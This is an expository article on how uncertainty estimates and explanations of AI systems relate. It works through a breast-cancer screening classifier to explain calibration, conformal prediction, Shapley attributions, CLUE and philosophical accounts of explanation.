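# Uncertainty Estimates and Explanations of AI Systems: How They Relate and What They Show About Trustworthiness and Safety

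## What does an uncertainty estimate tell a user, and what does an explanation tell?

An uncertainty estimate is a number, interval, set or phrase that indicates how far an AI system's output may be wrong. An explanation is a reason offered for that output. In a weather forecast, "70% chance of rain" contains an uncertainty estimate, and a note that a front is moving in from the west is an explanation. Both take work to produce for machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data, because even the builders find those rules hard to read. Uncertainty quantification, a field that comes from statistics, develops the estimates, and explainable AI (XAI) develops the explanations. The two fields work mostly separately, but developers who want to show that a system is safe or deserves trust draw on both.

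This example is invented, but it is close to the breast-cancer scenario used throughout the review *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020). A hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts women's scans into "cancer" and "no cancer". For a 61-year-old woman, the screen shows a prediction of "cancer" with 80% confidence and a short list of influential features: a cluster of bright specks in the left breast, then her mother's breast cancer. A radiologist must decide whether to call her back.

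The radiologist can use the 80% in a calculation, but not the list of features. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that the loss from a missed cancer is 100 times the loss from a false alarm. If p is the probability of cancer, the expected loss is 100p for reporting "healthy" and 1 − p for reporting "cancer", so the radiologist should call back every woman for whom p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. That includes a woman with a 5% chance of cancer.

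The confidence could still be 80% if the top entry in the list were a label that one scanner prints in the corner of each image, and the list would then give the radiologist good reason to disregard that confidence. But a list headed by the bright specks looks equally sensible whether the classifier is right about such women 95% of the time or 55%.

### What 80% has to mean

The calculation above is only as accurate as the number it uses. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed frequency, so that 80% of the women to whom it assigns an 80% probability of cancer have it. If only 60% do, the classifier is overconfident, and if 95% do, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. Any one woman either has cancer or does not, so testing her alone cannot show that 80% was the right figure.

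An uncertainty estimate can cause problems by being too high or too low. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that calls in a doctor instead of answering whenever the estimated chance of a mistake is above 5%, an arrangement known as selective prediction. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it would have got right. If the system is overconfident, patients get treatment they didn't need or miss treatment they did. Researchers usually call the share of cases the system answers itself "coverage", but that word also means how often a range or set of possible answers contains the true one, so "acceptance rate" is clearer.

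The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 65% of the time, the gaps are 10 and 5 points, and the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The result depends partly on where one draws the boundaries between groups, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

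Good calibration does not make a classifier useful. If one woman in 100 has cancer, a program that assigns every woman a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist cannot use it to decide whom to call back. Researchers therefore report accuracy alongside calibration, or use a measure that reflects both, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A classifier that is well calibrated on last year's patients can also be poorly calibrated on next year's.

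### Noise and ignorance

The classifier may give two women the same score of 50% for different reasons. One has dense tissue, in which healthy and cancerous patches look alike on this kind of scan. The other is 32, and the classifier's training data included hardly anyone under 40.

The first woman's case involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more examples of the same kind do not remove. The younger woman's case involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and which more data or a better model can reduce. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that the terms come from the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A more reliable clinical test would help with the dense tissue,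 and scans of younger women would help with the 32-year-old's case.

A standard piece of mathematics tries to separate the two. It starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Now suppose the hospital has an ensemble, several models that it trained separately for the same task. Then

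total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, and researchers read it as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the total minus the expected entropy. It measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which member to believe, and it counts as the epistemic part.

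In an ensemble of two, suppose one member gives the woman a 0.9 probability of cancer and the other gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction alone is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits of the total are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic. If both members instead give 0.5, the average and the total are the same, and a screen that shows only "50%" looks identical. But each prediction now has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

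For a quantity such as the width of a tumour, the same split uses variances. If two members predict 10 mm and 14 mm, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 4, and the epistemic part is the variance of the two predictions, also 4.

The arithmetic is correct, but researchers disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) takes the 0.9-and-0.1 case to its extreme, where only two candidate models remain after training and one gives a probability of 1 and the other 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still in play, since the data have already ruled out everything in between. The second reading follows from axioms proposed in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and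 colleagues, 2022), which also questions whether the total splits into a sum at all. The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. *Position* cites experiments, across a wide range of methods, in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the usual definition. In a hospital version of the construction, all the training scans come from scanner A, where the labels are coin flips. On scanner B, a single hidden fact determines every label, and scans from A carry no information about that fact. However many scans from A the hospital collects, the mutual information for a patient on scanner B stays at one bit, so the measure classes the uncertainty as epistemic. By the textbook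 definition it is not epistemic, because more training data from A never reduces it, although one labelled scan from B would remove it completely.

The example is contrived, and Young also shows that the doubt shrinks, though slowly, if even a small share of the training data comes from B. Still, the 32-year-old's case is similar, because another million scans of women over 60 may do very little to reduce the doubt about her. It is sensible to let "more data" include data from somewhere new. It also seems right to treat the split as Gillis and Trappenberg do, as a "modeling convention" that depends on the chosen model and features. A coin toss, for instance, is the standard example of pure chance, but it no longer counts as pure chance if someone measures the coin's exact physical state.

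### Where the numbers come from

An ordinary neural network outputs a probability for each answer, but it produces only one set of probabilities per input. The main methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

The most direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with a deep ensemble. Developers train several networks, often five, from different random starting points, then average their predictions and treat the spread as a sign of this uncertainty. The networks settle on different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and their predictions tend to diverge where data were scarce. In Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, deep ensembles are the benchmark for other methods to outperform. The drawback is that five networks take five times as much computing as one.

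Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on and run the same scan through the network, say, 50 times, they get 50 slightly different predictions. The mean is the output, and the variance is the uncertainty estimate. However, all 50 predictions come from variants of one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data.

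Language models need a different treatment because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One approach, called semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers share one meaning and the other three share another, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is and use the number or phrase it returns.

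Conformal prediction works on top of any of these and produces a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, called its coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the common "split" version. The steps below apply it to the screening classifier, with 99 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%.

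1. Train the classifier on one part of the data and keep 99 other women, whose diagnoses are known, for calibration.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that answer. Compute it for the true diagnosis of each of the 99 women.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, the 90th smallest, as the threshold. (Where the product is not a whole number, one rounds up.) Suppose it is 0.65.
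4. For a new woman, put into the set every answer whose score is no higher than 0.65.

The woman at 80% gets a score of 0.20 for "cancer" and 0.80 for "no cancer", so her set contains only "cancer". A woman at 55% gets scores of 0.45 and 0.55, so her set contains both answers, and the radiologist learns that the classifier cannot rule out either one at this level.

The 90% follows from a counting argument. The new woman's true score and the other 99 make 100 scores. If all 100 women come independently from the same population, her score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, or slightly more if there are ties. This argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. With a poor classifier, the coverage still holds, but the sets become too large to be useful. The guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage may be lower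 for a particular group, and it no longer applies when the new patients differ from the calibration cases.

### What an explanation contains

The list on the radiologist's screen is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. Many attribution methods draw on game theory, where the Shapley value splits a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

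Suppose the classifier uses two features and gives 10% when it has neither the specks nor the family history, 50% with the specks alone, 20% with the family history alone, and 80% with both. If the specks are added first, they add 40 points and the history then adds 30. If the history is added first, it adds 10 points and the specks then add 60. On average the specks add 50 points and the history adds 20, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 80%. The two features together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits those 20 points equally between them.

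Real classifiers have many more features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so software such as the widely used SHAP usually approximates the shares. Calculating the output "when it has neither" also requires a choice, because a classifier generally needs a value for every feature. The method can fill in the missing values with averages, for example, or with values from other patients, and different choices can give different shares.

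A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the specks, the classifier would have given this woman a 20% probability of cancer and predicted "no cancer". This helps answer a question people often have, which is why they got this answer and not another. But many different changes may flip the same prediction, and some of them, such as having a different mother, are no use to anyone. Natural-language explanations give the reasons in sentences, and large language models have made them easy to generate. "The scan shows a suspicious cluster, and the patient has a family history" reads better than a table of points, but it may not describe what the classifier computed.

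That risk applies to every form of explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the process that produced the output. Faithfulness matters for explanations in roughly the way calibration matters for confidence. Researchers can check calibration against later diagnoses, but a biopsy result can't show whether the specks accounted for 50 points.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

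Papers in both fields promise to increase trust, but the word is used for several things. Trust is a person's attitude to a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Reliance is acting on the system's output, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. A person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. A radiologist with 200 scans to read before the evening may rely on a classifier she doesn't trust at all, while another who trusts it may still order her own tests because hospital rules require them.

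Bhatt and colleagues describe a case in which doctors lose trust in a model even though its uncertainty estimates may be accurate. The model predicts the stage of a patient's cancer with 95% intervals, which are so wide that for many healthy patients they include early-stage disease. Doctors conclude that the tool is too vague and begin to override it every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower interval, covering the middle half of the predicted range, might have suited the task better. They aim for appropriate trust, which should be higher where the system is competent and lower where it is not. By that standard, a display that makes doctors trust a bad classifier more does harm.

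### How the two fields met

*Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* (Seuss, 2021), a short call to action, described the two fields as "so far never combined" and as "two sides of the same coin". Seuss argues that explanations show how a system reached a decision and uncertainty estimates show how reliable the decision is, so a system should provide both and indicate where the uncertainty comes from. In one of Seuss's examples, a program that reads emotions from faces reports that its confidence in classifying a person as sad is only 30% because something covers the mouth.

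"Never" was too strong, since Bhatt and colleagues had already described CLUE, a method that identifies which input features are responsible for a model's uncertainty. But for some time there was little overlap between work on uncertainty and work on explanations. In *Explaining Uncertainty*, a 2025 doctoral proposal, Schiller still found limited research there. Schiller distinguishes the uncertainty of explanations (would the list of features differ if the data were slightly different?) from explanations of uncertainty (which features make the classifier unsure?). Work on explaining uncertainty has since gained its own name, Explainable Uncertainty Quantification, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses.

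*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete survey so far of papers that build a quantified uncertainty into the explanation itself. It excludes papers that only report uncertainty as another measure of performance. A search of IEEE Xplore and Web of Science found 184 papers, and screening the abstracts left 74. References in the relevant papers added 5, and a full reading of the 79 left 46. Although the survey appeared in March 2026, its search closed in April 2025 and covered only peer-reviewed work, so it misses preprints and everything from the last year and a half.

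Löfström and colleagues find three roles for uncertainty in these papers. It can be an explanatory signal, as when the radiologist sees the confidence next to the prediction. It can qualify or constrain an explanation, for instance by attaching an interval to the 50 points that the specks received. It can also test an explanation, as when one measures how much the list of features changes after retraining the model or perturbing the scan. Elsewhere, however, the same survey treats explaining the uncertainty itself as a separate direction, and *ConformaDecompose* (2026) uses only two groups, uncertainty that explains a model's behaviour and uncertainty about explanations. Since the categories differ between papers, the field has probably not settled what it is studying.

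Seuss argued for joining the fields because the combination would improve people's trust, but most of the papers in Löfström and colleagues' survey evaluate their explanations through the model's accuracy or the stability of the numbers. Only a few, mostly in healthcare and human-computer interaction, consider whether people can interpret or trust the result, and those often rely on experts to judge whether an explanation fits existing domain knowledge.

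## Does reporting a model's uncertainty count as explaining it?

Researchers disagree about whether an uncertainty estimate, such as the 80% on the radiologist's screen, is itself an explanation. Some class it as one kind of explanation. Others say it complements explanations by supplying something they leave out. On a stricter view, with roots in philosophy and psychology, an explanation has to answer a "why" question, and a probability doesn't.

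This is partly a dispute about how broadly to use the word "explanation". But if a number counts as one, a hospital or bank with a duty to explain its decisions could meet that duty by sending people a percentage. Whether a number counts seems to depend on what needs explaining. The 80% can explain why the hospital called the woman back, but not why the classifier gave her that figure.

### The case for a broad definition

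Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability through uncertainty*, present uncertainty estimation as an XAI technique that gives "local and model-specific explanations". A local explanation concerns a single output, and a model-specific one depends on the kind of model that produced it. They worry that neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data and accuracy falls without any visible sign. Uncertainty estimates show users when to distrust an output, and Thuy and Benoit use them to pass doubtful cases to a human expert. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, likewise call epistemic uncertainty "a new form of explanation" because it points to gaps in the model's training.

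Thuy and Benoit's argument seems to need two premises. The first is that an uncertainty estimate helps people judge whether to trust a particular output, which is true if the estimate is well calibrated. The second is that any information that helps in this way explains the output, which is hard to accept. Suppose a radiologist reads the same scan and disagrees with the classifier. Her opinion is good evidence about whether to trust this particular output, but nobody would call it an explanation of what the classifier did. The spread of a deep ensemble is much the same kind of evidence, because it comes from comparing the outputs of different networks.

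The best argument for Thuy and Benoit's view is that XAI researchers already accept explanations that reveal little about how a model works. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) give two examples in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A program may explain that a bird is a cardinal because it resembles the cardinals in the training set. A counterfactual explanation can be as simple as pointing out that you would have caught the train if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. Both examples, however, identify something the outcome depended on, such as the resemblance or the time of arrival. A confidence of "80%" does not, so excluding it while accepting them is less arbitrary than it may seem.

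The broad definition also has some precedent. Brian Lim and Anind Dey built the Intelligibility Toolkit for context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to a user's circumstances, such as location or activity. The toolkit automatically generates explanations for eight types of question: what, why, why not, how to, what if, inputs, outputs and certainty. But a phone that reports "you are in a meeting" answers a "what" question without explaining anything, so the eight types are perhaps better read as a list of what users ask about.

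In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". On a literal reading, a confidence of 80% could count as evidence. One of the report's four principles, "knowledge limits", gives less support than it seems to for treating uncertainty as an explanation, because it is a rule about when to answer. Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues present it as a property that explanations should have, alongside being understandable and matching the system's process, and do not list it as a type of explanation.

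In the examples of knowledge limits given by Phillips and colleagues, the system includes a reason when it can't answer. A bird classifier given a photograph of an apple displays a message that it found no bird and so cannot answer, which they call "both an answer and an explanation". For a blurry photograph of a bird, the message is that the classifier found a bird but the image quality is too low to identify it. If the screen showed only "confidence 31%", the user wouldn't know whether to take a sharper picture or to photograph something else.

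### Uncertainty as a companion

Bhatt and colleagues divide transparency into procedural transparency about how developers built a model, for example through published code or data documentation, and algorithmic transparency about how the model behaves. Researchers had mostly treated explainability as a stand-in for algorithmic transparency. Bhatt and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a second, "complementary" form of it, because a model's reasons alone may not show whether it is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. They add that uncertainty estimates must be calibrated, since miscalibrated ones give people false information.

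Others also distinguish uncertainty estimates from explanations. Fan (2025) criticizes explanations of medical AI for not capturing how reliable a prediction is, and uncertainty estimates for lacking intuitive explanations. Seuss suggests displaying the decision, then the certainty, then the explanation, which treats certainty and explanation as separate.

Bhatt and colleagues are right that reasons alone are not enough, but this doesn't settle whether an uncertainty estimate is an explanation. Feature attributions and counterfactuals are both explanations, even though a feature attribution doesn't show which change would flip the prediction and a counterfactual doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it. An uncertainty estimate could likewise provide information that other explanations lack and still be an explanation itself.

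A better argument for keeping them apart is that they can be wrong in different ways. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation, since a system can reach a correct answer and give a false account of how it got there. Suppose the network gives a raw score of 95% to each woman in a group, but only 80% of them have cancer. Developers often correct this by adding a step that converts the 95% into 80%. The 80% is then the right uncertainty estimate, but the network still computed 95%. One could reply that the conversion is now part of the system, so 80% describes the system too, but it describes only the last step. People check an uncertainty estimate against what happens to patients and an explanation against what the system computed, so each check can support a different number for the same woman.

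Bhatt and colleagues write that when a system decides automatically, its uncertainty can help to show afterwards why it made that decision. If so, an uncertainty estimate can answer at least some "why" questions, which fits less well with a clean separation between reporting uncertainty and explaining.

### What a "why" question asks for

The strict view owes most to Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed research on explanation from philosophy and psychology in 2019. In Miller's account, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They might ask why the classifier predicted cancer instead of no cancer, or why this woman's result differs from her sister's. A good answer identifies a cause that made the difference. Miller also argues that people care more about causes than about probabilities, and that a statistical generalisation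 doesn't satisfy them unless someone explains what causes it.

This argument against the broad definition has two premises: that an explanation must cite something that made the difference between the output and an alternative, and that a confidence figure never does so. Both are open to objections, and Miller's evidence is mainly about what people find satisfying, which is not quite the same as what counts as an explanation.

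In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel proposed the inductive-statistical model, in which one explains an event by showing that it was very likely in the circumstances. On this model, one can explain why Jones recovered from a streptococcal infection by pointing out that he took penicillin and that nearly everyone who takes it for such an infection recovers. If Hempel were right, reporting an AI system's high confidence would come close to giving an explanation. The fact that women with scans like this one nearly always have cancer would explain why this woman has it.

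Wesley Salmon replied that a high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but vitamin C does not explain the recovery, because almost everyone who takes nothing recovers within a week too. In the other direction, paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get it, so the syphilis makes paresis unlikely and yet still explains it. Salmon proposed that what matters is whether a factor changes the probability. Among members of a group A, a factor C helps to explain an outcome B if

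P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

The classifier gives the woman an 80% probability of cancer, but only 20% if one removes the specks. The 80% alone explains nothing about the specks, but comparing it with the 20% shows that they matter, and a counterfactual explanation reports exactly these two figures. A drop from 8% to 2% would also show that the specks matter, so the probabilities don't have to be high. Probabilities can therefore help explain a prediction when someone compares them across a change in the input. The objection that explanations deal in causes and uncertainty estimates deal in probabilities is too simple because it overlooks this use.

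Salmon later concluded that statistical relevance is not enough to explain an event, and that an explanation must also identify causes. A storm is more probable when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, the specks are a sign of the woman's cancer and not a cause, so they don't explain why she has it. They can explain why the classifier predicts cancer, because the classifier takes them as an input.

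The second premise, that a confidence never makes the difference, is false for systems that act on a threshold. Under the rule from the start of the breast-cancer example, the hospital calls back every woman whose risk exceeds about 1%. Suppose one woman with a 5% risk gets a call and her neighbour, at 0.4%, does not. The difference in risk caused the difference in treatment, so citing it meets even Miller's standard. The same is true when a system passes a case to a doctor because its estimated chance of error is above 5%. In a similar case outside machine learning, the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", Phillips and colleagues treat "Tornado Warning" as a simple explanation for "Take Action", although it leaves out why the forecasters issued the warning.

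An uncertainty estimate can explain what a system does with a prediction, but it does little to explain the prediction itself. A classifier predicts cancer when cancer gets the highest probability. That is true of every woman it flags, so it does little to explain why it flagged a particular one.

Language models are a problem for the first premise because they usually choose their words partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. Suppose a model is asked the same question 100 times and answers A 73 times and B 27 times. When it answers B, the random draw made the difference, rather than anything in the question or the training. If every explanation must cite what made the difference, it can cite only the draw. On Salmon's approach, the facts that gave A a 73% chance and B a 27% chance explain whichever answer occurs, and those probabilities are part of the explanation.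 But 27% is the chance that the model answers B. It becomes an estimate of the chance that B is correct only if someone shows that the model's frequent answers are correct more often than its rare ones.

### Harder cases

A letter to a patient that contains only "73%" would probably satisfy Thuy and Benoit's definition, because the number concerns one output and bears on whether to trust that output. The letter could also count as evidence under the NIST definition, but it would have difficulty meeting NIST's requirement that the recipient understand it. The patient can't tell whether 73% is her chance of having the disease, the share of models in an ensemble that agreed, or the classifier's accuracy on earlier patients. Some patients may not understand even a properly labelled percentage. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of German and American participants could not say which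 of 1%, 5% and 10% is the biggest risk of getting a disease.

The statement "The classifier is uncertain because few patients like you were in the data" is different because it gives a cause. It is an explanation on any of the three views, but only of the uncertainty. It tells the 32-year-old why the classifier's prediction is less certain for her than for a 61-year-old woman, but not why the classifier rates cancer as more likely than not. The CLUE method, from *Getting a CLUE* (2020), also gives reasons for uncertainty.

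The sentence about few similar patients also contains more than the number behind it. Zhu and colleagues move from high epistemic uncertainty to a lack of data or training, and they use that step in a procedure for choosing explanations:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the usual explanation. An explanation describes the model, and the model is a poor guide to places where it saw little data.
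- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show a counterfactual, which is the most similar training case with a different label. The classes overlap in such places, so a small change is usually enough.
- If both are low, they show a feature attribution, which should be more stable there.

For most patients, then, the uncertainty only determines which explanation to show. When the procedure withholds the other explanations, the uncertainty itself becomes the explanation, but only if the model really is short of data. A high epistemic score does not establish that, because more data of the same kind may not lower it, as in Young's two-scanner example. "Few patients like you" is therefore a hypothesis about why the models disagree, which the hospital can test by counting the women under 40 in its training data.

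A prediction set that names two diagnoses gives a doctor more to discuss than a percentage does, but it isn't an explanation, because it is the output and can't also be the reason for the output. Suppose a classifier gives carcinoma 50%, a benign lump called a fibroadenoma 40%, and a cyst 10%. With the earlier conformal threshold of 0.65, the set contains carcinoma and fibroadenoma. The classifier has all but excluded the cyst, so it is more useful for the radiologist to ask what in the scan favours carcinoma over a fibroadenoma than to ask why the classifier favours carcinoma over a cyst. The radiologist would still need an attribution or a counterfactual to answer that question.

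Löfström and colleagues find it unclear whether a display of a feature's value and its variance is an uncertainty-aware explanation or only a description of how spread out some numbers are. Suppose the screen shows that the cluster of specks measures 6 mm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm (a variance of 1) across repeated measurements. Whether this explains anything depends on how the classifier uses the measurement. If the probability of cancer rises from 45% for a 5 mm cluster to 90% for a 7 mm one, measurement error accounts for much of the doubt about whether this woman has cancer. If the probability stays at 80% over the whole range, measurement error accounts for none of it. The display is the same in both cases, so on its own it only describes the input. An attribution with an interval, such as "the specks add between 35 and 65 points", does contain an explanation, and the interval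 shows how uncertain it is.

A classifier can assign the correct confidence to a prediction it made for a bad reason. Suppose doctors send every woman with suspicious specks to the hospital's newer scanner, the only one that prints a label on its images. One classifier has learned to detect the specks, and another has learned to detect the label. Both give 80% to exactly the same women, and 80% of those women have cancer. The two classifiers agree on every prediction and every confidence, and both are perfectly calibrated. But a faithful explanation of one would be false of the other, so the confidences can't provide that explanation.

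The difference matters once the hospital uses the newer scanner for everybody. The first classifier works as before, but the second now gives 80% to many healthy women. An ensemble might not have given any warning, because its members would all have agreed if they had all learned to use the label.

### Whether a number could meet a duty to explain

Thuy and Benoit would probably show the radiologist the same things as Bhatt and colleagues would. Both groups want people to see a model's uncertainty and a human to take over when it is high. They disagree mostly about whether to call uncertainty estimation XAI, a question of terminology that affects how researchers organise their field. For example, Löfström and colleagues cite Thuy and Benoit's framing in their introduction, but that paper is not among the 46 they analysed. They may have left it out because they excluded papers that only report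 uncertainty, or their search may have missed it.

Whether an uncertainty estimate can replace reasons is a question of substance rather than wording, because the two classifiers in the scanner example actually differ. Phillips and colleagues mention the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as laws that call for information about the reasoning behind a decision. The extent of these duties is a legal question, but we can still describe what a person would learn from an uncertainty estimate.

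Suppose a bank turns down everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, and tells an applicant by letter that hers is 27%. By the standard of the tornado warning, the bank has explained its decision. The letter gives the real cause and implies a counterfactual, that she would have got the loan at 19%. But Bhatt and colleagues list understanding, improving and contesting predictions among the purposes of transparency. The applicant now understands the bank's rule, but she has no way to contest the 27%. It might come from a payment she missed, or from a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Adding an uncertainty range, such as "between 22% and 32%", would not help her find out which.

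An uncertainty estimate alone is more useful to other audiences, such as developers. Bhatt and colleagues describe how developers could test a model on a set of patients that matches the people it will serve. High epistemic uncertainty on that set would suggest that the training data under-represent some group, and the developers could then look for that group and collect more data. They could start without knowing why the model made any particular prediction.

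Organisations also have an incentive to prefer the broad definition. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations can expose proprietary details, and that several explanations together may expose more than any one of them. A percentage is easy to produce and reveals much less. Under the NIST principles, a percentage alone would still fall short, because an explanation should also be understandable and reflect how the system reached its output. But a rule that adopted only the broad definition could let a bank give the applicant the 27% figure and nothing more. To prevent that, a duty to explain would have to cover the reasons for the estimate as well as the decision that follows from it. If a letter told the applicant that a missed payment in March accounted for 12 of the 27 points, she could check that against her own records.

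## Can a model's uncertainty itself be explained?

Researchers can explain a model's uncertainty with much the same tools they use to explain its predictions. Suppose the breast-cancer classifier gives a woman a 50% probability of cancer. A counterfactual explanation can show how her scan would have to differ for the classifier to be confident, and an uncertainty attribution can give each feature a share of the uncertainty. In experiments where researchers planted a cause of uncertainty, these methods have often found it. But they explain the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which can be too high or too low.

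*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of why explaining the prediction is not enough. The average of an outcome equals one feature, X, and its standard deviation equals another, Z. If the outcome is the width of a tumour, X might be the width measured on the scan and Z the blur of the image. An ordinary Shapley attribution explains the average, so it gives all the credit to X and none to Z, even though Z alone determines how far the true width is likely to be from the prediction.

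### The smallest change that removes the doubt

The counterfactual method CLUE searches for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model certain. Simply altering an image such as a scan, step by step, in whichever direction reduces the uncertainty fastest tends to fail, because a neural network can become confident about a picture that looks like noise to a person.

CLUE therefore searches only among plausible inputs. It uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks that learn from the same kind of data as the classifier. The encoder compresses a scan into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns such a list back into a scan. The space of possible lists is the latent space, and most points in it decode to something that looks like a real scan. CLUE looks for the z that minimises

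L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀).

Here x₀ is the original scan, x(z) is the decoded one, H is the classifier's uncertainty about x(z), and d is a penalty for moving away from the original. Suppose the original has an uncertainty of 0.9 and a penalty of 0, for a total of 0.9. A candidate with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.3 has a total of 0.4, which is better than the original and better than a candidate with an uncertainty of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.6. In the main experiments of *Getting a CLUE*, the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, multiplied by a weight. This penalty favours changing only a few features. The search starts from the encoding of the original and takes at most 35 steps. The difference between the original and the result marks the features responsible for the uncertainty. Starting from slightly different points can give several explanations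 for one scan.

The human test of CLUE measured whether people could use its explanations to predict when a model would be uncertain. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The cases came from data on law-school applicants and criminal defendants. The test had four versions, which differed in how the second case was chosen. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version, answering 18 questions. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the second case, 62% when another person had picked a similar real case, 62% when the case was random, and 53% when it came from a single step in the direction that reduced uncertainty fastest. Guessing would give about 50%.

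A gap of 20 points is large, but the 180 answers in each version came from only ten people. *Getting a CLUE* reports very small p-values but notes that its statistical test assumes the answers are independent, which they may not be. The study also measured how well people predicted the model's behaviour, not whether they made better decisions with its help.

CLUE's explanations depend on the autoencoder as well as on the classifier. A weak autoencoder smooths away unusual details, so passing an ambiguous handwritten digit through it makes the classifier more confident before any search begins. The explanation then highlights whatever the autoencoder could not reproduce. If the autoencoder, like the classifier, had been trained on few scans of young women, it might make a 32-year-old's scan look like an older woman's, and CLUE would give the difference as the reason for the classifier's uncertainty.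 *Getting a CLUE* suggests training the autoencoder on scans without diagnoses, which are easier to collect, but that would help only if they included young women.

### Sharing the uncertainty among features

Shapley values normally divide a prediction among the features. Watson and colleagues adapt them to divide the entropy of the answer, given whichever features are known. Suppose the classifier's uncertainty about a woman is 0.9 bits given neither the specks nor the family history, 0.5 given only the specks, 0.8 given only the family history, and 0.2 given both.

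| Order | Change due to specks | Change due to family history |
|---|---|---|
| Specks first | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Family history first | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Together the two features account for the whole fall of 0.7 bits. A feature has a positive value if learning it makes the answer less certain. The values don't show which answer is likely, since an uncertainty of 0.2 bits corresponds to a probability of cancer of either 97% or 3%.

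Calculating the 0.5 bits for "specks alone" requires knowing how uncertain the diagnosis is for someone who has seen only the specks. Training a separate model for every combination of features is rarely practical, so in their experiments Watson and colleagues keep the full classifier. They repeatedly fill in the missing features with plausible values, compute the entropy each time and average the results.

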